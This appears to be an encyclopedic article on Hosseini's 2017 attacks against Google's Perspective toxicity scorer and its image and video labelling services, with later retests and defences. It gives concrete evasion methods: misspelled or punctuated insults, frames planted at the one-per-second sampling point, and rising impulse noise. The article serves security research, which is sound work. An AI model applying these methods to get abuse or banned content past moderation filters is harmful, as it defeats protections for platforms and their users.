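# Hossein Hosseini's adversarial attacks on Google's Perspective and Cloud Vision APIs

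## Hossein Hosseini, Google's new services and adversarial examples in early 2017

Hossein Hosseini worked on the security of machine learning as a doctoral student in electrical engineering at the University of Washington. Between February and August 2017, he and his colleagues published attacks on three Google services for software developers: Perspective, which scores online comments for abuse; Cloud Vision, which labels images; and Cloud Video Intelligence, which labels videos. In each attack, they altered an input so that a person could still read or see it correctly but the service returned a wrong answer. They had no inside access to the services and used the web pages where Google let anyone try them. Their work belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of how trained models behave when someone tries to make them fail.

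### A student of network security

Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator, opened the demonstration page for Perspective on February 23, 2017. Hosseini's group tested it the next day and posted a paper on February 27. A news item from the University of Washington's ECE department, *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Platform for Defeating Internet Trolls* (2017), names Hosseini as lead author and Radha Poovendran, then the department's chair, as senior author. Poovendran is the founding director of the Network Security Lab, where Hosseini did this research, and his faculty page lists wireless and sensor network security and adversarial modelling among his fields. The other two authors, Sreeram Kannan and Baosen Zhang, were assistant professors in the department. Baicen Xiao, also from the lab, joined Hosseini and Poovendran for the work on images and video.

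Hosseini and his three co-authors on the Perspective paper had already written together in 2016, on time-series data. Hosseini and Poovendran had also worked with others on electricity metering in which some meters send falsified readings. Hosseini's earlier work on image noise mattered more for what followed. In 2015 he, Farzad Hessar and Farokh Marvasti published a fast filter for removing impulse noise, the speckle that appears in an image when randomly chosen colour values jump to their minimum or maximum. Two years later he used the same kind of noise to fool Cloud Vision, and the same filter to reverse the effect.

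Hosseini's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2019), brings together the Google attacks and later work on image classifiers. Poovendran chaired the reading committee, which also included Kannan and Payman Arabshahi. The university library dates the thesis to October 15, 2019.

His career after the thesis is harder to establish because several researchers share his name. Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2021) wrote *Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without Sharing Embeddings* at Qualcomm AI Research, but this Hosseini may or may not be the Washington graduate. The *Hossein Hosseini* page on dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, lists the paper but does not settle the question. The page also lists a 2001 paper on voice quality in mobile networks and a 2022 paper on public transit, which are unlikely to have the same author.

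### Three models for hire

By 2017 a company could use machine learning without training a model or running one on its own computers. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML among the firms that sold it as a service. The provider keeps the model on its own servers and publishes an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends an input and receives the model's output. Some of these platforms let customers train a model on their own data. Google's three services came already trained, which made them easier to adopt but meant that a single weakness could affect every customer at once.

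Perspective gives a piece of text a toxicity score from 0 to 100%, an estimate of how likely readers are to find it toxic. Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, who built it, defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave a discussion. For training data, they took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports two early uses of the tool. Wikipedia had applied it in a study of its editors' discussion pages, and *The New York Times* planned to run all its reader comments through it and pass the flagged ones to human moderators. The scores came back fast enough for a website to show commenters their own rating as they typed.

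Cloud Vision labels an image, with a confidence for each label, marks any faces, and transcribes any printed words. It also estimates how likely the image is to contain adult, violent, medical or "spoof" content. For one photograph of an antelope, the list of labels began with "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91% and went down to "Antelope" at 83%. A developer could use this output to sort a picture library or keep unwanted pictures off a website.

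**Cloud Video Intelligence**, new in March 2017, takes a video file stored on Google's servers and returns video labels, which name the main objects in the whole video; shot changes, which mark where scenes change; and shot labels, which describe each scene. The labels for Google's sample video of animals included "Animal", "Wildlife" and "Zoo", along with some about tourism. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, report that Google aimed the service at media companies with large catalogues, so that people could search videos as they search text. They add that platforms such as YouTube and Facebook could use automatic annotation to screen uploads for illegal content.

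All three services can be used to filter content, and someone whose comment or video keeps getting blocked has a reason to look for a version that passes.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong although a person still reads or sees it correctly. The usual mathematical statement treats the input as a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness values of an image, and the model as a function *F* that maps this list to a label. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that alters the label:

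minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *F*(*x* + δ) ≠ *F*(*x*).

The double bars measure the size of the change. One common measure is the largest change to any single number, which permits a faint change to the whole picture. Another is the count of numbers changed, which permits a few conspicuous dots. Many authors limit the size instead of minimizing it. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, look for any change no larger than a fraction ε of the maximum possible change. They also separate misclassification attacks, where any wrong label will do, from targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses a wrong label *y*\* in advance. The condition for a targeted attack is *F*(*x* + δ) = *y*\*.

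The formula uses the size of δ in place of human judgement, assuming that a small enough change will leave the content recognisable. This works tolerably for images but badly for text, where changing one letter can reverse the meaning and inserting a dozen spaces may not affect it. Perspective adds another difficulty because it returns a percentage, which almost any edit will shift slightly. Hosseini and his co-authors therefore defined an adversarial example for Perspective in words, as a modified text that contains the same abusive language as the original but receives a significantly lower score. In practice, the score has to fall below the threshold the moderators have set.

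### Attacking a model one cannot see

An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate how a small change in each input number affects the output, then change the most influential numbers in the direction that leads to an error. Customers of a cloud service cannot do this because the provider keeps the parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but knows neither its parameters nor its training data. A score gives much more information than a label alone, because the attacker can see whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. Perspective returned scores, and a website that displayed them as people typed would have given every commenter the feedback needed for a black-box attack.

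In early 2017, the main reason to doubt that hiding a model's parameters was enough to protect it was transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. Hosseini, Chen and their co-authors trace both the term "adversarial example" and this property to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Transfer occurs even between models with different architectures or entirely separate training data. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed a practical attack based on transferability and used it against models hosted by companies such as Amazon.

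In this method, the attacker collects a small set of labelled examples and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then generates adversarial examples against the substitute, sends them to the real service, and trains the substitute further on the labels the service returns, so that the substitute's boundaries between classes gradually approach the service's. Because the attacker has the substitute's parameters, they can calculate inputs that fool it. They then submit those inputs to the real service to see how many also fool it.

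In March 2017, Hosseini's group showed that an attack could work under what they called the blind model, in which the attacker never queries the target and has only a few labelled examples. For handwritten digits, they allowed 100 examples for training the substitute and 50 more for checking it. Their targeted attacks transferred to a neural network 66% of the time with ε at 10%, and 78% with ε at 20%. For comparison, they cite an average of 55.53% from Papernot's work, which used queries and a larger ε of 28.57%. The rates fell for photographs of German traffic signs, and targeted attacks on a sign classifier trained on Amazon's platform did especially poorly. Hosseini and colleagues suggest this was because the classifier got only 72.81% of unaltered signs right, and a model that unreliable is hard to steer towards a particular answer.

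They also suggested that transfer happens because an example made against the substitute resembles a slightly noisy copy of one made against the target. Ordinary classifiers give neighbouring inputs the same label, so the noisy copy still fools the target. The defence they built on this idea trains a classifier to reject perturbed inputs as invalid.

Hosseini and his co-authors attacked Google's services without a substitute model. For Perspective, they tried different spellings until the toxicity score fell. For Cloud Vision, they added random noise, increasing it with each attempt, and they note that they did not know the full set of labels the service could return. For Cloud Video Intelligence, they inserted a still picture into the video at regular intervals. Someone with no training in machine learning could have done the same, which makes these results more worrying for a deployed service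 than a more sophisticated attack would be.

### The assumption of benign use

Nearly all of these papers include the idea that people design and train machine-learning models on the unstated assumption that nobody will try to deceive them. The Perspective paper uses the phrase "benign settings", which also appears in the video papers and in the abstract of Hosseini's thesis. The Cloud Vision paper broadens this to "noise-free and benign settings", since a model can also fail when nobody is attacking it, for example because of rain on a camera lens. In the department's news item, Poovendran warned that a system designed for a benign environment and deployed in a hostile one "can have devastating consequences".

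The claim fits ordinary engineering practice better than it fits the research field. A team trains a model on examples, measures its accuracy on more examples of the same kind, and releases it if the accuracy is high. This procedure would not reveal what happens when a user misspells words on purpose. The claim would be unfair to the research field, since Marco Barreno and colleagues had published *Can machine learning be secure?* in 2006, and Hosseini cites it. Perspective's developers also called the system early-stage work and released their experiments, models and data so that others could look for weaknesses. Hosseini and his co-authors infer the assumption from how the finished services behaved, and they did not study how Google's teams had tested the services.

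Hosseini's remarks to UW ECE were more practical than Poovendran's. He said a filter should be judged by both the share of abusive comments it misses and the share of harmless ones it flags. He acknowledged that scoring the meaning of a phrase is hard, but thought defences in the algorithm and in the system around it could help.

### The papers, February 2017 to April 2018

The months below are when the papers first appeared online. Poovendran co-authored all of them, and dblp lists later conference or workshop versions of most.

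- **February 2017:** *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, with Kannan and Zhang. Misspelled or punctuated insults receive low toxicity scores.
- **March 2017:** *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, with Yize Chen, Kannan and Zhang. An extra "NULL" label lets a classifier reject altered inputs.
- **March 2017:** *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*. Image classifiers do much worse on pictures with reversed brightness.
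- **March 2017:** *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, with Xiao. A picture inserted every second or two takes over the labels of a video.
- **April 2017:** *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, with Xiao. Random noise changes the labels of an image.
- **August 2017:** Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, with Andrew Clark of Worcester Polytechnic Institute among the authors. The longer video study, which also covers the detection of scene changes.
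- **March 2018:** *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, with Xiao and Mayoore Jaiswal. Whether image classifiers go by shape, as people do, depends on how they are trained.
- **April 2018:** *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. Shifted colours fool a classifier while the object stays recognisable.

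## Misspelled insults and Perspective, from February 2017 to the service's closure

### Nine phrases from the demonstration page

Perspective's demonstration page offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the 2016 US election. On February 24, 2017, Hosseini and colleagues picked nine insulting samples and altered the abusive words in each. They put a dot inside a word, spaced out its letters, doubled a letter or swapped two. The toxicity score fell to 20% or lower every time. When they negated the insults in the nine phrases instead, the scores stayed high.

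| Sample phrase | Edit | Original score | Edited score | Negated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... you're an idiot" | "idiiot" | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer ..." | "st.upid" | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | "stuipd" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "Screw you trump supporters" | "S c r e w" | 79% | 17% | 68% |
| Mean of all nine | | 85% | 14% | 76% |

Perspective's toxicity score fell when an insult was misspelled, even though the meaning stayed the same, and remained high when the insult was negated. This suggests that Perspective relied heavily on whether certain words appeared and much less on what the sentence meant. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) gives the example of a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton's voters "are NOT idiots", which scored 86%. Deleting the last two words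 left an incomplete sentence that scored 25%.

Hosseini and colleagues also found that Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a toxicity score of 34%. They do not explain the figure, but it looks like a default for any word the model had not learned. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary has to replace every other string with a common placeholder, so it would treat "idiiot" and a random run of letters identically. In a full sentence, the harmless words around the placeholder could then lower the score further. However, Perspective was "somewhat robust" when the group altered toxic words at random, which counts against this inference. If every misspelling turned into the same placeholder, all of them should have worked equally well. The model may have learned some common misspellings from its training comments, or used fragments of words as well as whole ones.

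An edit that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to lower the score of another, so someone could compile a dictionary of altered insults and reuse it without testing each new comment. Hosseini and colleagues also suspected that the model was vulnerable to a poisoning attack, because the page invited users to say whether a score was right. If Google retrained the model on that feedback, coordinated users could submit false ratings until chosen phrases received low scores. The researchers did not try this, and they inferred the retraining from the feedback form alone.

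The nine phrases show that the weakness existed, but not how common it was. The group chose both the phrases and the edits by hand, and the paper does not report how many edits failed or how many queries each success took. However, the group varied the edits for demonstration and did not search for the most effective ones, so a determined attacker might have lowered the scores further.

They also did not ask readers to judge the results. This hardly matters for "idiiot", which anyone can read, but it matters more for the negated phrases. "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" is an odd thing to write, and some readers might take it as a taunt. Since Perspective estimates how readers will react, the 65% toxicity score it gave that sentence may have been partly justified.

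### Three remedies and their costs

Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences. The first was adversarial training, which here means adding altered insults to the training data with the same labels as the originals. They doubted anyone could cover every variant of every word. The second was to run a spell checker before the model, much as a noise filter can clean an image before a classifier labels it. They expected this to raise more false alarms, presumably because a checker that corrects "idiiot" will also turn some harmless slang or surnames into insults.

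The third was to block users temporarily after several of their comments had failed the threshold, since an attacker needs failed attempts to find an edit that works. The paper mentions no drawbacks to this, but its results suggest two. Someone with a ready-made dictionary of edits would rarely fail, and a filter that scores "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83% would block people who had insulted nobody. An attacker could also practise on the public demonstration page first.

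Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried the first two remedies on seven hate-speech classifiers from the research literature. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are hateful with the share of hateful comments found, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Automatically generated typos cut one word-based classifier's score from 0.76 to 0.27. A spelling checker brought it back to 0.68 and adversarial training to 0.67. The same type of classifier, trained on a smaller set of tweets, fell from 0.69 to 0.23, and the spelling checker raised it only to 0.43. Adversarial training barely helped against attacks that removed the boundaries between words. Classifiers that used sequences of characters resisted the attacks better than those that used whole words.

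### Repairs and new attacks, 2017 to 2023

Jigsaw's first response is visible in Perspective's scores. When Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano compared results from February and September 2017, scores for toxic comments had risen and scores for negated comments had fallen, although the negated comments still scored above 50%. They concluded that Google had been refining the model. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues retested the nine edited phrases from the Washington paper and got an average score of 72%, up from 14% in the original test.

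After the repair, the phrase with "idiiot" scored 94% and the one with "stuipd" 82%, but the warming phrase with "st.upid" reached only 38%. *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, a summary of the work by the Finnish research institute HIIT, says Perspective has become resilient to simple typos. This is more accurate for doubled and swapped letters than for inserted dots.

Gröndahl and colleagues then combined two other kinds of alteration and lowered the scores of all nine phrases to below 40%, the range Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic. They also found the opposite error, in which adding a common swear word to "Food is amazing" raised its score from 2% to 68%.

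Kahu and Ahuja later confirmed in *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) that the original edits had stopped working, reporting that the altered phrases now received high toxicity scores. They give no figures for these scores, and the paper's references suggest that the experiments took place much earlier, around spring 2019. Other alterations still worked. The most effective combination moved about 80% of the tweets tested out of the toxic range, and Perspective returned no score for another 7%.

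Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano had meanwhile built a fix that needed no change to Perspective. They took 24 toxic comments from the demonstration site and, for each, generated 1,000 mildly altered versions and 1,000 more severely altered ones. Perspective's average score fell to around 50% or below for 18 of the 24 comments in the milder set and 22 in the more severe set. The researchers then filtered comments before passing them to Perspective. The filter searched each comment for strings that approximately matched a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike symbols, inserted punctuation and repeated letters, and restored the plain spelling.

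In the milder set, the repaired comments scored within three percentage points of the originals in all but three cases, but processing took about twice as long. The test was favourable, however, because the researchers had taken their list of toxic terms from the same 24 comments. A website would have to guess in advance which words its users would disguise.

In *White-to-Black* (2019), Gil, Chai and colleagues automated the attack. They trained a substitute classifier on Wikipedia comments and calculated which single-letter changes would mislead it most. They then trained a second neural network to imitate those choices without repeating the calculation. Many of the comments it altered also misled Perspective, an instance of transferability. Changing about five letters in each of 136 toxic comments lowered their average score from 90% to 67%.

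In 42% of cases the comment's score fell below 70%, the threshold for "toxic". That figure includes comments that became "uncertain", so the effect was weaker than the 2017 paper had achieved by hand on an earlier version of the service. Gil and colleagues also tested the altered sentences on human readers, which the Washington group had not done. Their annotators judged 87.6% of the altered toxic sentences to be toxic, against 89.8% of unaltered ones, so the changes had hardly weakened the abuse.

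*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), written by Jigsaw engineers and their colleagues at Google, was Jigsaw's fullest public answer. They acknowledge that fixed vocabularies are vulnerable to misspelling and describe a model that doesn't use one. The model reads a comment as bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and averages the blocks with weights based on those scores. It learns the scoring during training, and so learns which groups of characters are useful. A doubled letter then changes a few blocks and leaves most of the word intact.

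To test this, Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with look-alikes, at rates from 0 to 50%. With no replacements, the new model performed about as well as the existing Perspective and two other language models. It did best at every higher rate, although all the models got worse as the rate rose. Further training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced restored its performance completely. Adversarial training thus worked better than Hosseini and colleagues had expected, although the look-alikes in training presumably came from the same list as those in the test.

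Lees and colleagues also describe training data relevant to the suspected poisoning risk. Human annotators working offline supplied all the toxicity labels for comments taken from Perspective's live traffic, so users' feedback did not set them. At its launch on December 9, 2021, the new model handled only ten newly added languages, and English comments still went to the older system. Lees and colleagues call the work against adversarial attacks "ongoing".

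By 2023 critics were testing Perspective on meaning more than on spelling. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins wrote 250 short examples for *Critical Perspectives* (2023). Most were correctly spelled remarks that they considered harmful, such as stereotypes, blackmail and sexual harassment. Perspective had an F1 score of 0.08 on this benchmark, called SASS, and rated all 18 of the harmless examples containing swear words as toxic.

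The 0.08 is weak evidence about Perspective's ordinary performance. Piedras and colleagues kept many of the examples because Perspective had scored them below 50%, and they supplied the human ratings themselves. Some of those ratings are debatable. They expected high toxicity for "You shouldn't think that way", which depends entirely on context. OpenAI's GPT-3, given two worked examples, scored 0.61 on SASS, but on 1,000 randomly chosen tweets from another benchmark it beat Perspective by only 0.52 to 0.48. The result for swear words is more convincing because it agrees with what Gröndahl and colleagues found five years earlier.

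### Other moderation services

Other moderation services also relied on surface words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited Perspective, a second Google service, and services from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries using four collections of hateful and harmless text. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, and they missed hateful statements that contained no slur.

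The errors differed greatly between services. On a collection of mostly implicit, machine-written hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Amazon's service missed 52% and flagged 7%. On longer comments written by people, Google's other service, Natural Language, missed 2% of the toxic ones but flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Natural Language marked 385 statements as toxic in one set of 400 about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

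Perspective missed some of the implicit hate speech because of the choice of threshold. It ranked this speech above the harmless text fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught more of it but also raised more false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. Their audit swapped the names of groups within sentences and did not misspell insults, so it does not show how well these services would withstand the 2017 edits. The companies may also have changed their models since 2024.

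### A measure that kept changing

Developers also used Perspective to evaluate language models, which its makers had not planned. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* in June 2023 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had used it this way. In the standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, a model continues the beginning of a sentence several times and Perspective scores the continuations. Developers also used the scores to remove toxic text from training data. Vasserman warned that a strict filter could also remove harmless writing about certain identities because online abuse mentions them so often.

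A measure of this kind has to give the same text the same score each time, and Perspective did not. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used the service to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 50% had fallen to under 12,000, from about 22,000 in the original scores, which dated from before September 2020.

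They then rescored the output of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that was then about six months old. The toxicity results of 13 models changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd even though its output was the same. The same drift could distort research on making models less toxic. If a team scored its own model's output with the current version of Perspective but copied a rival's older score from a published paper, it could mistake a change in the service for an improvement in its method. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not notify users of every one, and customers had no way to request an earlier version.

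The updates that corrected Perspective's scores for the misspelled insults of 2017 also made its older scores impossible to reproduce. Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that no further comparison will be possible. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and declining demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers customers no direct help in moving to another service.

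Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data. They argue that using Perspective for both purposes hides its mistakes, because the evaluation cannot detect what the filter wrongly removed. They also doubt that the obvious replacements would solve the problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name.

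Researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve a point of comparison. The archive contains only the scores the service returned when they queried it, so it cannot be used to recover the scores of earlier versions or to score new text. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions it gave its annotators. Without the models from early 2017, nobody can repeat the test of the nine phrases on the system that Hosseini and his colleagues attacked.

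## Noise and inserted frames against Google's image and video services, from March 2017

On March 24, 2017, a month after testing Perspective, Hosseini and colleagues took three sample videos from Google's Cloud Video Intelligence demonstration page and inserted the same still picture into each one at regular intervals. Inserting the picture once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second, was enough to make the labels for the whole video describe the picture instead. After the group added a photograph of a car to a film about animals, the top label was "Audi", with 98% confidence.

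The picture had to go in what Hosseini and his colleagues called "appropriate places". They did not identify these places in the March paper, but explained how to find them in a longer paper in August 2017.

### How the team found the sampling rule

A minute of video at 25 frames per second contains 1,500 frames, and most are nearly identical to their neighbours, so labelling systems often process only a sample. To learn which frames Google's service used, Hosseini and colleagues first submitted the same video several times. The labels and confidence scores were identical each time, so the service was not picking frames at random.

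They then made a one-minute film that showed only a photograph of a building. The service returned ten labels, all related to buildings. When they replaced the first frame of every second with a photograph of a car, all the labels described cars, including "Bumper" and "Audi RS 4". When they instead replaced any one of the later frames in each second, all the labels described buildings. The labels therefore depended only on the first frame of each second. The same was true of other videos, regardless of their length, frame rate or compression format.

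The service divided each altered video into 60 shots because it treated every inserted picture as a scene change. But it gave all 60 shots building labels unless the car was in the first frame of each second. The service evidently compared frames throughout the video to find scene changes, but used only one frame in 25 to identify objects.

This is the most convincing experiment in the Google papers. The videos differed only in the position of the inserted frame, and the labels changed completely.

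### Planted, blended and noisy frames

Once the group knew the rule, they didn't need to know anything about the model that recognised objects. They put each of four pictures (a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop) into the first frame of every second of the three sample videos. In all 12 combinations, the top label described the inserted picture, with a confidence of 95 to 99%. The error came from the choice of frames, since the image classifier correctly labelled the ones it received.

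In the March test, the group inserted a picture every two seconds. Half the sampled frames still came from the original video, but none of the labels described it. The group did not explain why, but a likely reason is that the inserted picture was the same each time, while the original frames varied and so gave less support to any single label. When the group inserted the picture less often, some videos received labels for both the picture and the original video.

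An attacker could also replace the first frame of every second with the matching frame from another video. The service then gave the altered video the same labels as the other one, although they shared only one frame per second. A banned video could get the labels of a harmless one this way.

The attack also depends on viewers not noticing the inserted frames. Hosseini and colleagues argued that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture, and at 25 frames per second each frame lasts 40. They did not test this on viewers. They also cited a 2014 study by Mary Potter and colleagues on detecting the meaning of pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds, so some viewers would probably notice a picture of a car appearing every second.

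A less visible version blended the two images. Each new frame was 75% original and 25% planted picture:

new frame = 0.75 × original + 0.25 × planted picture.

The service still returned labels only for the planted picture, although a person would mostly see the original in the blended frame. Adding 5% impulse noise to the same frames produced entirely irrelevant labels.

Standard adversarial examples, with small changes calculated to mislead a classifier, did not fool the service. Hosseini and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. Elsewhere, they suggest video compression would probably remove such faint changes. They do not describe how they made the examples, so poor transferability could also explain the failure.

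Scene-change detection required a different attack because it compared neighbouring frames. The group wrote their own detector, which counts the pixels at each grey level and reports a new scene when the counts change sharply. Its results mostly matched Google's, so they could plan their edits on it and expect them to work on Google's too. They hid every scene change in the three sample videos by averaging the frames around each cut. Raising all the pixel values of one frame by 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, created a false scene change.

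### Sampling at random

To defend against planted frames, Hosseini and colleagues proposed still sampling one frame per second but choosing it at random. Suppose an attacker has replaced one of the 25 frames in each second of a one-minute video. All 60 samples are planted frames under the fixed rule, but with random sampling each has a 1 in 25 chance of being planted, so on average 2.4 of the 60 would be planted and the rest would show the real content.

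Random sampling weakens the attack but does not fully block it. The chance of sampling at least one planted frame is still 1 − (24/25)⁶⁰, or about 91%, so the labels depend on how the service combines its results across frames. But an attacker would have to replace about half the video to control half the samples, which any viewer would notice.

The group could not change how Google sampled frames, so they instead planted pictures at random positions, two in every second of video. At 25 frames per second, this would put about 4.8 planted frames among 60 samples. The service returned mostly the original labels and none for the planted picture.

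The remedy requires no extra processing, although the same video could receive slightly different labels each time. An attacker could still get around it by blending the planted picture faintly into every frame, so that any sample would contain it, but the group did not test this. Viewers would then see a constant ghost image instead of a brief flash, which might reveal the attack.

Google does not seem to have replied publicly to the video papers. In its coverage of the attack, Marketing Dive reported that the service was in beta and that no Google product, including YouTube, was using it. This limited the immediate harm, but Google had built the service for outside customers, who could not change how it sampled their videos.

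### Adding noise until the labels change

On April 7, 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tested Cloud Vision with impulse noise. A colour image stores three values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. At noise density *p*, each value *x* becomes:

- 0 with probability *p*/2
- 255 with probability *p*/2
- *x*, unchanged, with probability 1 − *p*.

For each image, Hosseini and his colleagues recorded the service's output for the original and then submitted a copy with 5% noise. If the attack failed, they tried 10%, and continued in steps of 5% until the service returned completely different labels. For images of faces or text, they continued until the service no longer detected the face or read the text.

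They needed a mean density of 14.25% for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection of labelled images, and the attack had worked on all of them by 35%. For 40 photographs of faces, the mean was 23.8%. These densities are the share of colour values affected, and the share of pixels affected is much higher. If the noise affects each of a pixel's three colour values independently, as the formula implies, the pixel is unaffected with probability (1 − *p*)³. At a density of 14.25%, this is 63%, so the noise affects about 37% of the pixels.

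| Test | Noise density | Pixels touched |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, mean | 14.25% | 37% |
| Faces, mean | 23.8% | 56% |
| ImageNet photographs, all fooled | 35% | 73% |

The attack needed very few queries. With steps of 5%, a mean density of 14.25% corresponds to fewer than three noisy copies per image. Because the steps were coarse, the API would probably have failed on many images at a slightly lower density. Gaussian noise, which shifts every colour value by a random amount, gave similar results.

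Hosseini and colleagues judged for themselves whether the new labels were unrelated to the picture, and some cases are debatable. The label for a teapot changed to "Biology", which is clearly wrong. But a noisy photograph of an antelope received "Ecosystem" at 84%, followed by "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower", and "Ecosystem" is arguably vague rather than false. The results for faces are less ambiguous because the service either detected a face or did not.

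The group also did not ask anyone else whether the noisy pictures were still recognisable. Their own judgement that the objects were easy to recognise is plausible at 10 or 15% noise but less certain at 35%, where noise affects nearly three quarters of the pixels. The claim that the attack always succeeds depends on the images with 35% noise.

### Why filtering restored the labels

The group then cleaned the noisy images before submitting them, using Hosseini's 2015 filter for impulse noise and a blurring filter for Gaussian noise. Cloud Vision returned mostly the same labels as it had for the originals. For the antelope, it returned all eight original labels, each within one percentage point of its original confidence. It also found the faces again and read the text.

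Impulse noise is easy to reverse because it changes some pixel values to 0 or 255 and leaves the rest unchanged. The corrupted values are easy to spot, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. At a density of 14.25%, about seven of the eight values around a corrupted one are intact on average, so a weighted average of the intact values gives a good estimate of the original. The classifier doesn't remove the noise first, so it processes the speckle as if it were fine detail in the scene.

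Hosseini and colleagues concluded that Google could make the service more robust by adding a filter, without changing the model. Their test favoured this approach because they knew which noise they had added and chose a filter to match. They also did not consider an attacker who knows about the filter. If the filter identifies noise by looking for pixel values of exactly 0 or 255, for example, the attacker could use 5 and 250 instead.

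### Adversarial example or ordinary corruption

Hosseini and colleagues regarded their noisy images as a form of adversarial example, but Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the result in a different category. They cite it among studies of the fragility of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image and were the standard image classifiers of the time. They discuss adversarial examples separately. For a classifier *F*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*, they distinguish two measures:

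- **Corruption robustness** is the average of P(*F*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*) over common corruptions *c*, such as noise, blur and fog.
- **Adversarial robustness** is the minimum of P(*F*(*x* + δ) = *y*) over all changes δ smaller than some limit.

Corruption robustness is how often a classifier is right on images damaged without regard to that classifier, while adversarial robustness assumes that someone has chosen the most harmful small change. The Cloud Vision attack is closer to a test of corruption robustness, because the noise was random and far from small. It was also partly adversarial, since the attacker kept raising the noise density until the service failed.

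The distinction matters in practice because a system can resist one kind of change and not the other. Cloud Video Intelligence withstood calculated adversarial examples but failed with 5% random noise in its sampled frames. Cloud Vision was vulnerable to both. MIT students made imperceptible changes to a photograph of four guns, and Cloud Vision labelled it as probably a helicopter (Morris, 2017, *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*). A filter that removes visible speckle might do nothing against such an attack.

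Sensitivity to noise was a general weakness of image classifiers at the time, including Google's. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test classifiers on 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. Impulse noise was the hardest kind for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, raising its error rate from 43.5% to 92.3%. ResNet-50, a later network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images and about 77% on images with impulse noise.

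Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried filtering every image before classifying it, using a standard noise-removal method that adjusts its strength to the estimated noise. ResNet-50's average error across all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's, rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the filter blurred useful detail in images that had other kinds of damage. This weakens the advice that a service can simply add a noise filter, though it doesn't contradict the Washington result, which used filters matched to the noise.

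### Retests of Cloud Vision, 2019 to 2021

Two years after the original test, noise still changed Cloud Vision's labels. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) added impulse noise to 100 photographs of cats, at densities of 1 to 4%. The attack succeeded almost every time against Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Clarifai. Amazon's service did better, correctly labelling roughly half the images across four simple alterations: two kinds of noise, rotation and colour removal.

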